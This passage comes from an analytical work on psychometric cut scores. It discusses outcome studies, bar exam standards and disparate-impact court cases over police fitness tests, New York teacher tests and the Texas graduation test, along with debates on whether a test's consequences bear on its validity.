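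| 70 to 74 | 24 | 12 |
| 75 to 79 | 22 | 11 |
| 80 to 84 | 20 | 11 |

In both cases, higher scores go with fewer errors, and a researcher would report that the exam predicts performance. With the steady slope, each additional five points goes with two fewer errors per 1,000 patients, so the argument for raising the cut score from 60 to 65 applies equally to raising it from 65 to 70, and from 70 to 75. A board could decide to tolerate at most 26 errors per 1,000 patients and set the cut score at 65, but the limit of 26 would be the board's own choice.

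If the curve bends, the data are much more useful for choosing a cut score. A cut score above 70 would turn away people whose patients do almost as well as anyone's, which makes 70 a reasonable upper bound. Candidates in the high 50s are about as dangerous as those in the low 50s and make more than three times as many errors as those in the low 70s. It would be hard to justify licensing them, so 60 is a reasonable lower bound.

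The board still has to choose a score between 60 and 70. Candidates who score in the high 60s make seven more errors per 1,000 patients than the best doctors. A higher cut score prevents those errors if the patients see a better doctor instead, but patients in a rural county may be worse off if failing these candidates leaves them with no doctor. Under the edition of the professional standards that Kane quotes, the level should be high enough to protect the public but not so high as to be "unreasonably limiting".

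Real curves are less helpful. The Canadian complaints study found one significant bend, in the clinical decision-making score on the written exam. Complaints became more frequent as scores fell from 600 to 450, with no systematic change above or below that range. On this scale, first-time takers from Canadian medical schools average 500, with a standard deviation of 100. If scores follow a bell curve, a cut score of 450 would fail about 31 percent of these first-time takers, and one of 600 would fail about 84 percent. Bounds that far apart would be of very little use to a board choosing a cut score.

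The flat stretch below 450 is also suspect, because doctors had to pass the written exam to get a license. The data would have included few doctors with very low scores, and those few had made up for their low scores on the rest of the exam.

### Ho's objection to setting standards by prediction

Some testing programs choose the score that predicts an acceptable result, rather than looking for a bend in the relationship between scores and later performance. ACT, for example, set its college readiness benchmarks where a student has about a 50 percent chance of earning a B or better in the corresponding college course. Ho (2012) objected in *Off Track* that a cut score chosen this way depends on both how much the program demands and how well the test predicts performance.

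The mathematics is short. Measure both the test score and the later result in standard deviations from their averages. If the later result has to be at least Y, and the correlation between the two is r, then the test score that predicts Y is

X = Y / r

Suppose the program wants students to reach at least the 20th percentile of later performance, which is 0.84 standard deviations below average. If the test predicted perfectly (r = 1), the cut score would also be −0.84, and 80 percent of students would pass. With a correlation of 0.6, the cut score falls to −0.84 / 0.6 = −1.4, and 92 percent pass. With a correlation of 0.3, it falls to −2.8, and almost everyone passes. The cut score falls even though the program's standard stays the same, because when a test predicts poorly, the best guess about any student's later performance is close to the average, which meets the standard.

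For a standard above the average, the effect reverses and a weak test gives a very strict cut score. Ho's extreme case is a test unrelated to the later result, which would put every student "on track" for a below-average standard, even though no cut score on that test is appropriate.

The cut score for doctors would also depend on how strongly the test predicts complaints, even if the regulator's tolerance for complaints stayed the same. A regulator might accept a predicted rate of at most 5 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice. In the Canadian data, the average rate was 3.1, the average communication score was 511, and the complaint rate rose by 38 percent for every drop of two standard deviations, or roughly 200 points. The predicted rate would reach 5 at a score of about 215, and almost no one scores below that. If the complaint rate doubled over the same 200 points on a longer,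 more reliable test, the predicted rate would reach 5 at about 375, and about 6 percent of doctors would fail.

Ho accepts that such predictions are accurate but objects that people will read the cut score as a level of achievement. This matters most for labels such as "on track". A licensing board can defend its cut score more easily, because failing very few people may be the right decision if the exam barely separates good doctors from bad ones. But the board shouldn't then describe that score as the point where competence begins, since a better exam would have a different cut score.

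Ho advises programs to check first that the test predicts well enough to justify any cut score, and then to set the cut score by some other method. They can add a statement about later performance afterward, with great caution, and keep checking whether the relationship between scores and performance holds. Using panels like those that set medical cut scores, and outcome studies to check the exam itself, would fit this advice.

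### Do lower cut scores lead to more lawyer discipline?

Lawyers could supply some of the evidence that is missing for doctors, because each state sets its own cut score for the bar exam, while the USMLE has a single national one. According to The Bar Examiner (2023), passing scores range from 129 to 145 on the 0-to-200 scale of the Multistate Bar Examination, the exam's multiple-choice part. Someone with a score equivalent to 135 can practice in some states but not others, so there are records of lawyers whom a stricter state would have failed.

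*Bar Examinations and Bar Passage* compares New York's cut score of 133 with California's 144 and notes that nobody claims law is harder to practice in California. It attributes such differences mostly to each state bar's culture and history. Different cut scores can be logical, since two states could agree about what a score of 135 means and still disagree about how much risk to accept in return for more lawyers. But a state that inherited its cut score without making that choice can't defend it this way.

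In *Examining the California Cut Score*, Winick, Quintanilla and colleagues (2020) used disciplinary statistics from 48 jurisdictions and found that higher cut scores did not bring greater public protection. They also found, from data on 85,727 people who took the bar exam over 21 sittings, that higher cut scores made the profession less diverse. Winick is at Monterey College of Law, a California school whose graduates would benefit from a lower cut score.

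Robert Anderson and Derek Muller, both law professors, reached the opposite conclusion in a 2019 essay, *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*. They compared individual California lawyers rather than states, and found that those with weaker bar exam results were more likely to be disciplined or disbarred during their careers. They predicted that a lower cut score would admit lawyers with a higher risk of discipline. They acknowledged that exam results predicted discipline only modestly and that their public data were incomplete, and they asked the state bar to repeat the analysis with its own records.

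Both findings could be correct. Suppose that 15 percent of the lawyers in a lenient state would have failed in a strict one, and that 3 percent of this group face discipline within ten years, compared with 2 percent of other lawyers. The lenient state's overall rate would be 0.15 × 3 + 0.85 × 2 = 2.15 percent, against 2 percent in the strict one. Variation in how actively states investigate lawyers would hide a difference that small. The comparison of 48 jurisdictions is therefore weak evidence that low scorers are no riskier. But a finding that risk rises as scores fall can't justify a cut score of 144, because it would equally support 150.

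Discipline is also a questionable criterion for the bar exam. Lawyers often face discipline for taking clients' money or ignoring their calls, and the exam doesn't test honesty or diligence. A lawyer who loses a case because she doesn't know the law may never face a complaint, since her client may not realize what went wrong.

In 2020 California lowered its cut score to the equivalent of 139. The state will eventually have its own disciplinary records for lawyers who scored between 139 and 143, whom it would previously have failed. It can then compare them with lawyers who scored just above 144, since both groups are subject to the same investigators and rules.

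## Police and teacher tests in court: when judges accept a cut score

American judges sometimes decide whether a cut score is justified, usually because someone who failed a test claims that it discriminates. They hear much of the evidence that a testing program would gather for itself, but they judge it by rules that Congress and earlier courts wrote for employers.

### How a cut score reaches a judge

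Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination. In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Under this doctrine, called disparate impact, an employer can break the law unintentionally by using a test that one group fails far more often than another.

In *Catherine Natsu Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, set out the steps of such a case. The applicants must first show that the groups' pass rates differ significantly. The employer must then prove that the test is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", the wording Congress adopted in 1991. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by identifying another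 practice that would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less disparate impact.

For the first step, federal agencies generally treat a group's pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. Judge Kimba Wood applied this rule of thumb in the Southern District of New York's *Gulino, et al v. Board of Education, et al* (2015).

Whether a test breaks this rule depends partly on its cut score. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and one group averages one standard deviation less than the other. If the cut score is the higher-scoring group's average, 50 percent of that group and 16 percent of the other pass, a ratio of 0.32. If the employer lowers the cut score by two standard deviations, the pass rates become 98 and 84 percent, a ratio of 0.86, which satisfies the rule. An employer can often avoid a lawsuit this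 way, without proving anything about the job. The complaints that reach court are therefore almost always that a cut score is too high.

Teachers can also bring a constitutional challenge when a state is responsible for the test. A teaching license is a property right, as ACT (2017) explains, so the Constitution requires notice and other procedures, such as a chance to retest, before a state takes one away.

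### Running 1.5 miles in 12 minutes

The Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority (SEPTA) runs public transit in Philadelphia. In 1989 it began overhauling its police force, whose officers patrol the subway alone and on foot. Two years later it hired Paul Davis, an exercise physiologist, to design a fitness test for applicants. Davis rode the trains with officers for about 20 hours and asked 20 experienced officers how much exertion the job required. They thought it reasonable to expect an officer in full gear to run a mile in 11.78 minutes. Davis rejected their estimate because he believed anyone could run that fast.

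He decided instead that officers needed an aerobic capacity of 50 milliliters of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute. When he found that this would have a "draconian" effect on women, he lowered the figure to 42.5, which corresponds to running 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. SEPTA rejected every applicant who took longer. In 1993 and 1996, 55.6 percent of the men and 6.7 percent of the women who took the test passed. Five women who had failed sued in 1997, and the Department of Justice brought its own case.

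The procedural evidence for 42.5 was poor. Davis had discarded the officers' estimate and then his own first figure, and the trial judge's opinion didn't explain how he knew that 42.5 would be enough. One of SEPTA's experts later defended discarding the officers' estimate, arguing that serving officers were older and had an interest in a standard they could meet. That argument gives a reason to distrust a low number, but not to choose 42.5 over 40 or 45.

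The trial judge upheld the run in 1998. He relied on Davis's expertise and on studies of SEPTA's own force, which linked higher aerobic capacity to more arrests and commendations.

### "More is better"

The appeals court sent the case back in 1999. It held that when a cut score has a disparate impact, the employer must show that it measures "the minimum qualifications necessary for successful performance of the job". An expert's judgment alone was not enough, and neither were SEPTA's studies, which showed at best that aerobic capacity mattered to the job, or, in the court's phrase, that "more is better".

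SEPTA's statistician, Bernard Siskin, testified that arrests rose in a straight line with aerobic capacity, so the data could justify any cut score. The court pointed out that an employer could then choose a cut score high enough to exclude virtually all women. Outcome studies of doctors have the same weakness when care improves steadily with exam scores, but SEPTA lost the ruling because of it.

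The court also doubted that arrests rose in a straight line with aerobic capacity. Officers with a capacity below 37 had averaged 13.6 arrests, and those at 48 or above had averaged 13.9. The court repeated a Supreme Court warning that judges should examine studies with great care if an employer commissioned them to defend a test it was already using.

The Federalist Society's *The U.S. Department of Education and Two Court Decisions Probe the Limits* criticizes the decision for treating a search for the best candidates, rather than minimally qualified ones, as a violation of Title VII. This overstates the rule, which applies only to a cut score with a disparate impact. The court suggested that SEPTA could validate a lower minimum and reward officers who exceeded it. It also accepted that an employer might rank applicants by score if the test covered nearly the whole job, as a typing test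 does for a typist. The rule is still demanding, and the paper contrasts the decision with Allen v. Entergy, also decided in 1999, in which the Eighth Circuit gave employers more latitude. The same evidence could therefore be enough to uphold a cut score in one part of the country but not in another.

### Success rates above and below the line

After five more days of testimony, the trial judge upheld the run again. This time the Third Circuit appeals court agreed, by two votes to one, in *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (2002).

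The evidence that persuaded the majority concerned tasks that officers have to perform. In one study, people who passed the run succeeded on 12 job standards between 70 and 90 percent of the time, and people who failed it between 5 and 20 percent. In another, 84 percent of those who passed could carry out an emergency assist, compared with 14 percent of those who failed. (In an assist, an officer runs to help a colleague, often for five to eight city blocks, and has to arrive with enough energy to be useful.)

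The majority also had to decide what "minimum qualifications" meant. The plaintiffs argued that a cut score was too high if some of the people below it could do the job. The majority replied that, on this view, a test would be too strict even if those who failed had only a 1 percent chance of success. It accepted the trial judge's reading of the phrase as "likely to be able to do the job". That reading is close to Kane's descriptive assumption, which concerns likelihood and allows exceptions.

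The court therefore decided the case on external evidence, which was more useful than the arrest studies because it compared people with a level of performance the job required. But average success rates above and below a cut score are weak evidence that it is in the right place. Suppose equal numbers of applicants are at each of seven fitness levels, and their chances of success on a police task are 5, 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 and 95 percent, rising by 15 percentage points at each level. The table shows the average success rates a study would find above and below three different cut scores.

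| Lowest level that passes | Average success of those who pass | Average success of those who fail |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 65% | 12.5% |
| Fourth | 72.5% | 20% |
| Fifth | 80% | 27.5% |

An employer could defend any of these cut scores by saying that, on average, people who pass are likely to succeed and people who fail are not. Those averages don't show how likely applicants near the cut score are to succeed. If the fifth level is the lowest that passes, the employer rejects people with a 50 percent chance of success, and if the third level is enough, it hires people with a 35 percent chance. To apply its definition, the court needed the success rate of applicants who took, say, 12 minutes and 15 seconds.

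A footnote in the 2002 opinion comes closer to this. It says the studies showed that projected success "dropped off markedly" for people who took more than 12 minutes. A sharp drop at that point would be strong evidence for the cut score, but the percentages the majority reported are also compatible with a steady decline. An earlier study by Robert Moffatt, another SEPTA expert, did not single out 42.5 either. After a run of about three minutes, people with an aerobic capacity of 45 or more lost 7 to 8 percent of their ability to perform physical tasks, while those below 45 lost 30 percent. Because Moffatt divided the groups at 45, his results can't show whether someone at 43 would perform more like the higher group or the lower one.

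The criterion also had to be justified. At the first trial, the plaintiffs' lawyer asked Davis whether he and a colleague had used their "own intellectual creativity" to devise the measures of success, and Davis agreed, calling that "a nice way of saying it."

### Officers who failed the run

Licensing boards rarely learn how people below the cut score would have performed, but SEPTA employed some of them. It had tested serving officers since 1991, and many had failed. Judge Theodore McKee made these officers central to his dissent. SEPTA had promoted ten officers who failed their fitness tests and had commended others. Through a clerical error, it had also hired a woman who failed the run. She became a decorated officer and one of the force's two instructors in defensive tactics.

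The majority answered that SEPTA could not discipline serving officers who failed, because an arbitrator had sided with their union in its challenge to the policy. The ruling explains why SEPTA kept those officers but not, as McKee noted, why it promoted them. One excellent officer can't refute a claim about what is likely, and McKee acknowledged that her record had no statistical weight. Comparing all the officers who failed with those who passed would have given much better evidence. According to the 1999 opinion, SEPTA had never checked whether officers who failed had harmed its work.

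McKee also objected to the timing of the run. Applicants took it up to two and a half years before they started work, and SEPTA did not retest them before they went on patrol. The studies linked an officer's performance to fitness at the time of the task. The majority thought it fair to expect applicants to train before the run, since nearly all the women who trained could pass after a moderate amount. But if moderate training can remove the deficit, a slow run at application is weak evidence of an officer's fitness two years later.

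McKee's best example of research done to defend a cut score was a study of suspects' fitness. Davis had recruited 31 people to stand in for suspects at a University of Maryland track while the university's team was there. After the plaintiffs complained, SEPTA's side removed the nine team members, but 14 of the remaining 22 were trained athletes.

The evidence supports requiring some fitness for a job that involves running to emergencies, but it gives much less reason to choose 12 minutes over 13. According to McKee, the US Navy allowed men in their twenties more than 13 minutes for the same distance.

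### New York's two teacher tests

Starting in 1993, New York State required new teachers to pass the Liberal Arts and Sciences Test (LAST), and New York City could hire only state-certified teachers. Black and Latino applicants sued the city's Board of Education in 1996. A revised test, the LAST-2, replaced the original in 2004. In 2012 the court found the original test discriminatory, and the next year it let affected teachers seek individual compensation, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Gulino v. The Board of Education of the City of New York*.

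In June 2015 Judge Wood ruled on the LAST-2. Black and Latino applicants had passed at between 54 and 75 percent of the white rate, so the board had to show that the test was job related. She applied five requirements from a 1980 ruling on a New York police exam:

- The test makers must have carried out a suitable analysis of the job.
- They must have built the test with reasonable competence.
- The test's content must be related to the job.
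- The content must also be representative of the job.
- The scoring must usefully select applicants who can do the job better.

The LAST-2 failed at the first step, which undermined the other four, because the company that built the test never listed the tasks that teachers perform. A state task force had decided in 1988 that all teachers needed a basic understanding of the liberal arts. The company drew the LAST-2's content from the original test and from college course requirements, and asked teachers to rate how important that content was.

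Wood gave an example to show why the ratings couldn't fix this. Suppose the true importance of reading comprehension is 9, of logical reasoning 4 and of leadership 20. A survey that asks only about the first two will make reading comprehension look like the most important teaching skill.

Educators on the panel set the cut score by estimating how many multiple-choice questions a minimally qualified teacher would answer correctly, which James Outtz, the neutral expert appointed by the court, called a typical process. But Wood found that she couldn't tell whether the scoring selected better teachers, because nobody had first defined what the job entailed. The panelists had to imagine a minimally qualified teacher without an established account of what such a teacher needs to know. In Kane's terms, they set a cut score without an adequate performance standard. Wood decided the case on the lack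 of this procedural evidence, and agreement among the panelists would not have made up for it.

By then the state had introduced a successor, the Academic Literacy Skills Test, which measures reading and writing. In 2014, 48 percent of Black candidates, 56 percent of Hispanic candidates and 75 percent of white candidates passed, according to state data in Chalkbeat's *New York’s newest literacy test for aspiring teachers gets judge’s OK* (2015). The Black and Hispanic pass rates were 0.64 and 0.75 times the white rate, both below four-fifths. The state argued that the calculation should include only people who had completed a teacher preparation program. Wood didn't settle that dispute, because she found the test job related.

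Her August ruling, the Southern District of New York's *Gulino, et al v. Board of Education, et al* (2015), has the same title as the June one. This time the developers had surveyed teachers about their work, and 1,655 rated 105 tasks. A focus group then linked reading and writing skills to 20 of the 34 tasks classed as critical. Outtz still concluded that the developers had not properly validated the test. Wood agreed that the job analysis was imperfect but ruled that the state didn't need it. As part of a reform that won it almost $700 million in federal money, New York had adopted detailed standards for how teachers should teach and what students should learn. Those standards redefined the job in ways that serving teachers could not yet have described. Under them, every teacher was expected to teach literacy, whatever the subject, so Wood held that a test of literacy skills was "inherently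 job related".

To choose the cut score, 18 educators used versions of the Angoff method, and the state's education commissioner made the final decision. Wood accepted the panel's work. She applied federal guidelines under which a cut score should be reasonable and consistent with "normal expectations of acceptable proficiency within the work force", and noted that an employer could rely on a professional estimate or look for a natural break in the distribution of scores.

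The panels for the LAST-2 and its successor set their cut scores in nearly the same way, but Wood upheld only the successor's. The difference was in the documents that defined the job. That is a legitimate reason, because a clear performance standard gives a panel something to translate into a score. But the documents are better evidence for testing literacy than for any particular cut score. Wood's argument about the job would have equally supported a cut score five correct answers higher. The test's content came from the standards for eleventh-grade students, and a kindergarten teacher could reasonably ask why she needs that level. The state's answer was a policy decision that applied to all teachers. Wood did not require evidence that people just below the cut score teach worse than people just above it.

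### When the program departs from its panel

Richardson v. Lamar County Board of Education (1989) concerned a teacher who lost her job after failing Alabama's certification tests. Judge Myron Thompson, of the federal court in Montgomery, found that panelists' ratings had produced cut scores too high to represent minimum competence. None of the more than 500 teachers who took the core exam the first time the state gave it would have passed with the original cut score. The test developer then lowered the cut scores through a series of mathematical adjustments, and Thompson ruled that the resulting scores had no rational relationship to competence.

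When nobody passes, the panelists most likely misunderstood the task or rated what an ideal teacher should know, so the program was right not to use their number. But it was a mistake to treat that number as a starting point, because subtracting points from a flawed cut score doesn't correct the flaw. The developer could have retrained the panel or convened another, and compared the results.

Policymakers often adjust a panel's recommendation, as the USMLE committee may. This doesn't invalidate the cut score if they have a reason connected to the performance standard. For example, a committee could choose the lower end of a reasonable range because the state can retrain weak teachers after hiring them. The Alabama adjustments started from a number that had already failed as an estimate of competence, so the final cut score wasn't based on the panel's judgment or any other evidence about teachers.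 The absurd pass rate exposed this procedural failure.

### Why the profession's Standards carried little weight

The experts in the June 2015 case used different guidelines. Outtz relied mainly on the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies use to enforce Title VII. The board's expert was Chad Buckendahl, whose work on licensing exams and comparing methods is discussed above. He considered the AERA, APA and NCME Standards the most relevant guide, and argued that the survey of teachers was enough to show that the tested skills mattered.

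Wood sided with Outtz partly because Buckendahl had relied on the Standards, which gave her another reason to doubt his conclusions. Under Supreme Court precedent, the Guidelines deserve "great deference" as the enforcing agency's interpretation of Title VII. She held that the Standards deserved no such deference because they come from a professional association, not from executive branch officials. In 1999, the Third Circuit had similarly refused to follow the principles of another professional body, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, wherever they conflicted with the law.

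Wood preferred the Guidelines for their legal authority. That doesn't show they are better science, so it gives a licensing board no reason to prefer them when checking whether its cut score is sound. Applying the Standards might have led to the same outcome, because they also base the required level on what the occupation calls for, which the developers of the LAST-2 had not established.

In 2024 the Supreme Court weakened the argument that courts should follow the Guidelines because federal agencies issued them. It held in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, and need not accept an agency's reading just because the text is ambiguous. A judge could now treat the Guidelines and the Standards more equally, as evidence of good practice, although earlier rulings that rely on the Guidelines still stand.

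### Defensible is not the same as valid

SEPTA's expert set the cut score of 42.5 using a method that no testing specialist would recommend, and the court upheld it. New York's panel for the LAST-2 used a standard method, but a court rejected its cut score. Both rulings make sense as law, but neither shows how good the cut score was.

Courts decide whether a party has proved its case. In 2002 the appeals judges could overturn the trial judge's findings of fact only if those findings were clearly wrong, and the majority conceded that statisticians might disagree about the studies. Its ruling therefore means that a reasonable judge could believe SEPTA's experts. A testing program should ask the harder question of which cut score the evidence favors.

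The cut scores that reach court are also not a representative sample. If a poorly supported cut score fails men and women, or Black and white applicants, at similar rates, applicants have no disparate-impact claim against it. A cut score that is far too low will produce few failures and therefore few plaintiffs. A court can still reject a well-validated cut score if the applicants identify an equally useful alternative that excludes fewer of them. The Texas graduation test raises the related question of whether unequal effects on different groups count against validity itself.

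### The 2025 executive order

Federal agencies have since become less involved in these cases. On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which directs them to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. In the SEPTA litigation, the Department of Justice had sued alongside the five women and, in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, opposed Supreme Court review of the minimum-qualifications ruling. Under the order, applicants can expect much less help of this kind.

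An executive order can't repeal a statute, however, and Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII in 1991. Applicants can still sue on their own, as the New York teachers did, and the Lanning rule binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware until the Third Circuit or the Supreme Court changes it. The order will probably lead to fewer cases, because private plaintiffs must pay for experts to challenge an employer's studies. Employers still need the same evidence to support a cut score, but those who face less risk of a lawsuit have less reason to commission the studies.

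## The Texas graduation test: whether a cut score's effects bear on its validity

In the 1990s, Texas students had to pass the exit-level Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to get a high school diploma. They first took its reading, mathematics and writing sections in tenth grade, and Black and Hispanic students failed far more often than white students. Two Hispanic advocacy groups, the GI Forum and Image de Tejas, and several students who had failed sued the Texas Education Agency. In *GI Forum Image De Tejas v. Texas Educ. Agency* (2000), Judge Edward Prado of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas upheld the requirement after hearing five weeks of testimony. Much of the testimony concerned the test's effects on students, and testing specialists have long disagreed about whether such effects bear on validity.

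### How Texas arrived at 70 percent

In the summer of 1990, the State Board of Education set the cut score at 70 percent, with 60 percent for the first year. Prado's opinion gives three grounds for the choice: the state's previous graduation test had used 70 percent, committees of educators had given advice, and there was a general sense that 70 percent of the required material was enough mastery for a diploma.

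The first ground is weak, because Texas had designed the new test to demand more complex thinking than the old one. If the questions were harder, 70 percent correct was a higher standard than before. In the third ground, the performance standard is itself a percentage, so there is almost nothing to check in the descriptive assumption. But a percentage of correct answers depends on which questions the test contains, as Glass showed with "firm" and "girl". Texas adjusted later versions of the test for differences in difficulty, which kept the level steady from year to year but couldn't show that it was right.

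The board had projections of how many students would fail each section at 70 percent. The figures for Black and Hispanic students are minimums.

| Section | Black students | Hispanic students | White students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 73% | 67% | 50% |
| Reading | 55% | 54% | 29% |
| Writing | 62% | 45% | 36% |

Officials expected the real failure rates to be lower, because students try less hard on a trial test that doesn't count. In October 1991, 67 percent of Black, 59 percent of Hispanic and 31 percent of white tenth graders failed.

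Walter Haney, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, had read the board's minutes and concluded that it chose the cut score arbitrarily. According to *The Case Against TAAS*, published by FairTest, a group that campaigns against such uses of tests, he added that this cut score maximized the adverse impact on Black and Hispanic students. The October 1991 results are consistent with this, at least for Black students. If the exam gave a single score and each group's scores followed a bell curve of the same width, the 31 percent failure rate among white students would put the cut score half a standard deviation below their average, and the 67 percent rate among Black students would put it 0.44 above theirs. The cut score would then be almost midway between the two averages, where the gap in pass rates is widest. The gap was 36 percentage points, and moving the cut score by one standard deviation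 in either direction would have reduced it to 22 or 23.

Seventy percent could still be the right cut score. A well-justified score could fall at the same point by coincidence, and the calculation would give the same result.

### Florida's rules on notice and teaching

Prado had only one binding precedent directly on point, *Debra P. v. Turlington* (1981), decided by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that then covered both Texas and Florida. In 1978 Florida had begun requiring students to pass a test of basic literacy and mathematics to graduate, starting with the class of 1979. By May 1979, about 20 percent of Black seniors had not passed, compared with 1.9 percent of white seniors.

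The appeals court reasoned that students who attend school and pass their courses expect a diploma, and that this expectation is a form of property. A state therefore has to give adequate notice before it adds a test, and Florida had not. The test also has to cover what the schools teach. Florida had conceded that it had not tried to find out whether they were teaching the required skills, so the court sent the case back for more evidence. The judges also agreed that withholding diplomas immediately would punish Black students for the inferior education they had received in segregated schools. Florida then won, and the Florida Department of Education's *Summary of Debra P. v. Turlington* records that it could deny diplomas to members of the class of 1983 who had not passed.

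These are sensible conditions for any graduation test, but a state could meet both with almost any cut score.

### The experts in Texas

The state's main witness on testing, Susan Phillips, described how teachers and specialists had reviewed each question, including whether schools had taught the material. She thought that differences in achievement could plausibly explain the differences in results. She also estimated that 44,515 minority students who had failed on their first attempt in 1995 had been successfully taught the material by 1997. (Texas schools had to give extra teaching to students who failed.)

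Prado found that number credible and gave it considerable weight. But students had at least eight opportunities to pass before graduation. A student with a 30 percent chance of passing each time would have a 94 percent chance of passing at least once in eight independent attempts, even without learning anything more. The state argued that the retakes made undeserved passes more likely, which should have made Prado more cautious about treating a later pass as proof of learning.

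For the plaintiffs, Martin Shapiro criticized the developers for favoring questions that students with high total scores tend to get right and other students tend to get wrong. When one group has higher total scores on average, such questions also tend to separate the groups. Prado said he could not quarrel with Shapiro's evidence, but he held that questions for a test meant to expose problems in schools could be chosen on grounds other than their effect on particular groups.

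Haney presented evidence that students, especially minority students, were repeating ninth grade or dropping out in large numbers, often just before the test. FairTest reports his finding that the graduation rate for Black and Hispanic students fell from about 60 to about 50 percent after the requirement began and had not recovered eight years later. The white rate also fell but returned to 70 percent within a year. The state replied that schools had stopped promoting students automatically at the start of high school, which could also explain the dropouts. Prado thought this explanation just as plausible and found no proof that the test was responsible. The requirement applied to the whole state at once, so researchers could not compare Texas schools that had it with Texas schools that didn't.

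Haney also questioned the benefits in *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*, published after the ruling. He argued that Texas students' gains on NAEP did not confirm their dramatic gains on TAAS, and that their SAT mathematics scores had worsened relative to the rest of the country. If he is right, part of the improvement that impressed the court came from students getting better at taking TAAS.

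### The ruling

A regulation under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibited policies with a disparate impact in federally funded programs. Prado found such an impact, though the evidence was mixed. On the first attempt, the Black pass rate was less than half the white rate, below the four-fifths guideline. After retakes, the recent graduating classes met the guideline. The EDU Ledger's *Texas Test Patterns* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers gave final failure rates of 20 percent for minority students and 10 percent for white students. The ratio of the pass rates, 80 percent to 90 percent, is 0.89, which meets the guideline even though minority students were twice as likely to end up without a diploma.

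The state then had to produce evidence that the test had a "manifest relationship" to a legitimate educational goal. Its goals were to hold schools, teachers and students accountable and to ensure that everyone learned certain essentials. This burden was much lighter than SEPTA's, which was to prove that its running test measured minimum qualifications.

Prado distinguished a test of mastery from a test that predicts later success. Texas required graduates to have mastered 70 percent of the tested essentials, and he thought this was for the state to decide. Because Texas was not claiming that students who scored 70 percent would do well at college or work, it didn't need evidence that they would. Prado relied on a 1975 bar exam case, in which the court said that a 70 percent cut score had no significance on its own but represented the examiners' considered judgment about minimal competence.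 Texas had used trial results, consulted educators and phased in the higher score. Its officials had also considered how many students might fail and decided to take the risk.

The failure projections, which the plaintiffs saw as a reason to reject 70 percent, counted in the state's favor as procedural evidence that the board had chosen that score knowing how many students were likely to fail. The projections do show deliberation, but a board can know that two-thirds of a group will fail without knowing what will happen to those students afterward, or whether the benefits to everyone else are worth it.

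The plaintiffs could still have won by identifying an equally effective alternative. They suggested a sliding scale, on which good grades could make up for a low test score. Under the existing rule, a student with excellent grades who never scored above 68 percent in mathematics could not graduate. Prado rejected the proposal because nobody had shown that it would motivate students and schools as effectively as the existing rule.

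In *GI Forum v. Texas Education Agency*, an article for officials who run state tests, Schafer (2000) concluded from the case that states should have an educational justification for how they set cut scores. That is good advice, though Texas won with a fairly thin justification. Private plaintiffs can no longer bring the same claim, because the Supreme Court held in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001) that individuals cannot sue to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact regulations.

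### Whether effects belong to validity

The Texas plaintiffs complained mostly about the test's effects. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, had made the most influential argument for considering effects when judging validity. In 1989 he defined validity as a judgment about how well evidence and theory support both the inferences people draw from test scores and the actions they base on them. In *Standards of Validity and the Validity of Standards in Performance Assessment*, Messick (1994) described validity and fairness as social values that have force outside measurement, wherever people make evaluative judgments and decisions.

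Messick's (1995) main concern was that harm should not come from a flaw in the measurement, such as leaving out part of what the test should cover or picking up something irrelevant. He did not think that every harmful effect makes a test invalid, though critics sometimes read him that way.

Shepard asks for more evidence in *Evaluating Test Validity*, which uses the example of school readiness tests. A school that uses one to decide which children should wait a year needs to show that low scorers do worse in kindergarten. It also needs evidence that waiting helps them, since they may be the children who would gain most from starting. Shepard (2016) later restated her view that validity includes both intended and unintended effects.

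Popham and William Mehrens thought effects were important but wanted to study them under a name other than validity. Popham, whose 1997 article is titled "Consequential Validity: Right Concern, Wrong Concept", took validity to concern the accuracy of what people infer from a score. Mehrens wrote the same year that it would be "unwise" to confuse the quality of a measurement with the effectiveness of a treatment or the wisdom of a decision. Cizek agrees with them. His NAGB slides, *Evidence based on Consequences of Testing*, give the example of an accurate cancer test, whose diagnosis is still correct even if it devastates the patient.

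Welner, an education policy researcher, objects that Mehrens's argument suited a time when the immediate purpose of tests was to measure learning. Governments now use tests to change how schools behave. Texas, for example, defended its graduation requirement partly by arguing that it made students work harder.

For Kane, whether a cut score's effects bear on its validity depends on the claim being made. If the claim is that a student has learned about 70 percent of the material, harm to the student doesn't make it less true. But a rule that students below 70 percent should not graduate has to be justified by its effects, both good and bad.

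The 2014 Standards are close to Messick's narrower position. They list consequences as a source of validity evidence, but count an unintended effect against validity only if someone can trace it to a flaw in what the test measures. Other effects may be good reasons not to use the test. Standard 1.6 separately requires people who recommend a test for its indirect benefits, such as better teaching, to present evidence for them. This requirement applies to Texas's claim about motivation.

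Suzanne Lane and Scott Marion wrote the validity chapter in the fifth edition of *Educational Measurement*, which NCME published in December 2025. Lane's earlier *Validity Evidence for Assessments* includes consequences among the types of evidence a program should collect. It gives four examples of what the state must show for a graduation test, none of which concerns the cut score: that the test's content represents the state's curriculum, that results would be similar with other questions, that irrelevant skills don't distort scores, and that schools gave students the chance to learn the material.

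### When the test measures the wrong thing

The Texas complaint alleged that the exam tested subtleties of English instead of what students still learning the language had been taught. Prado didn't find the test flawed, but suppose the complaint had been right. A student who knows 75 percent of the mathematics loses ten points because she misreads the word problems, scores 65 and is denied a diploma.

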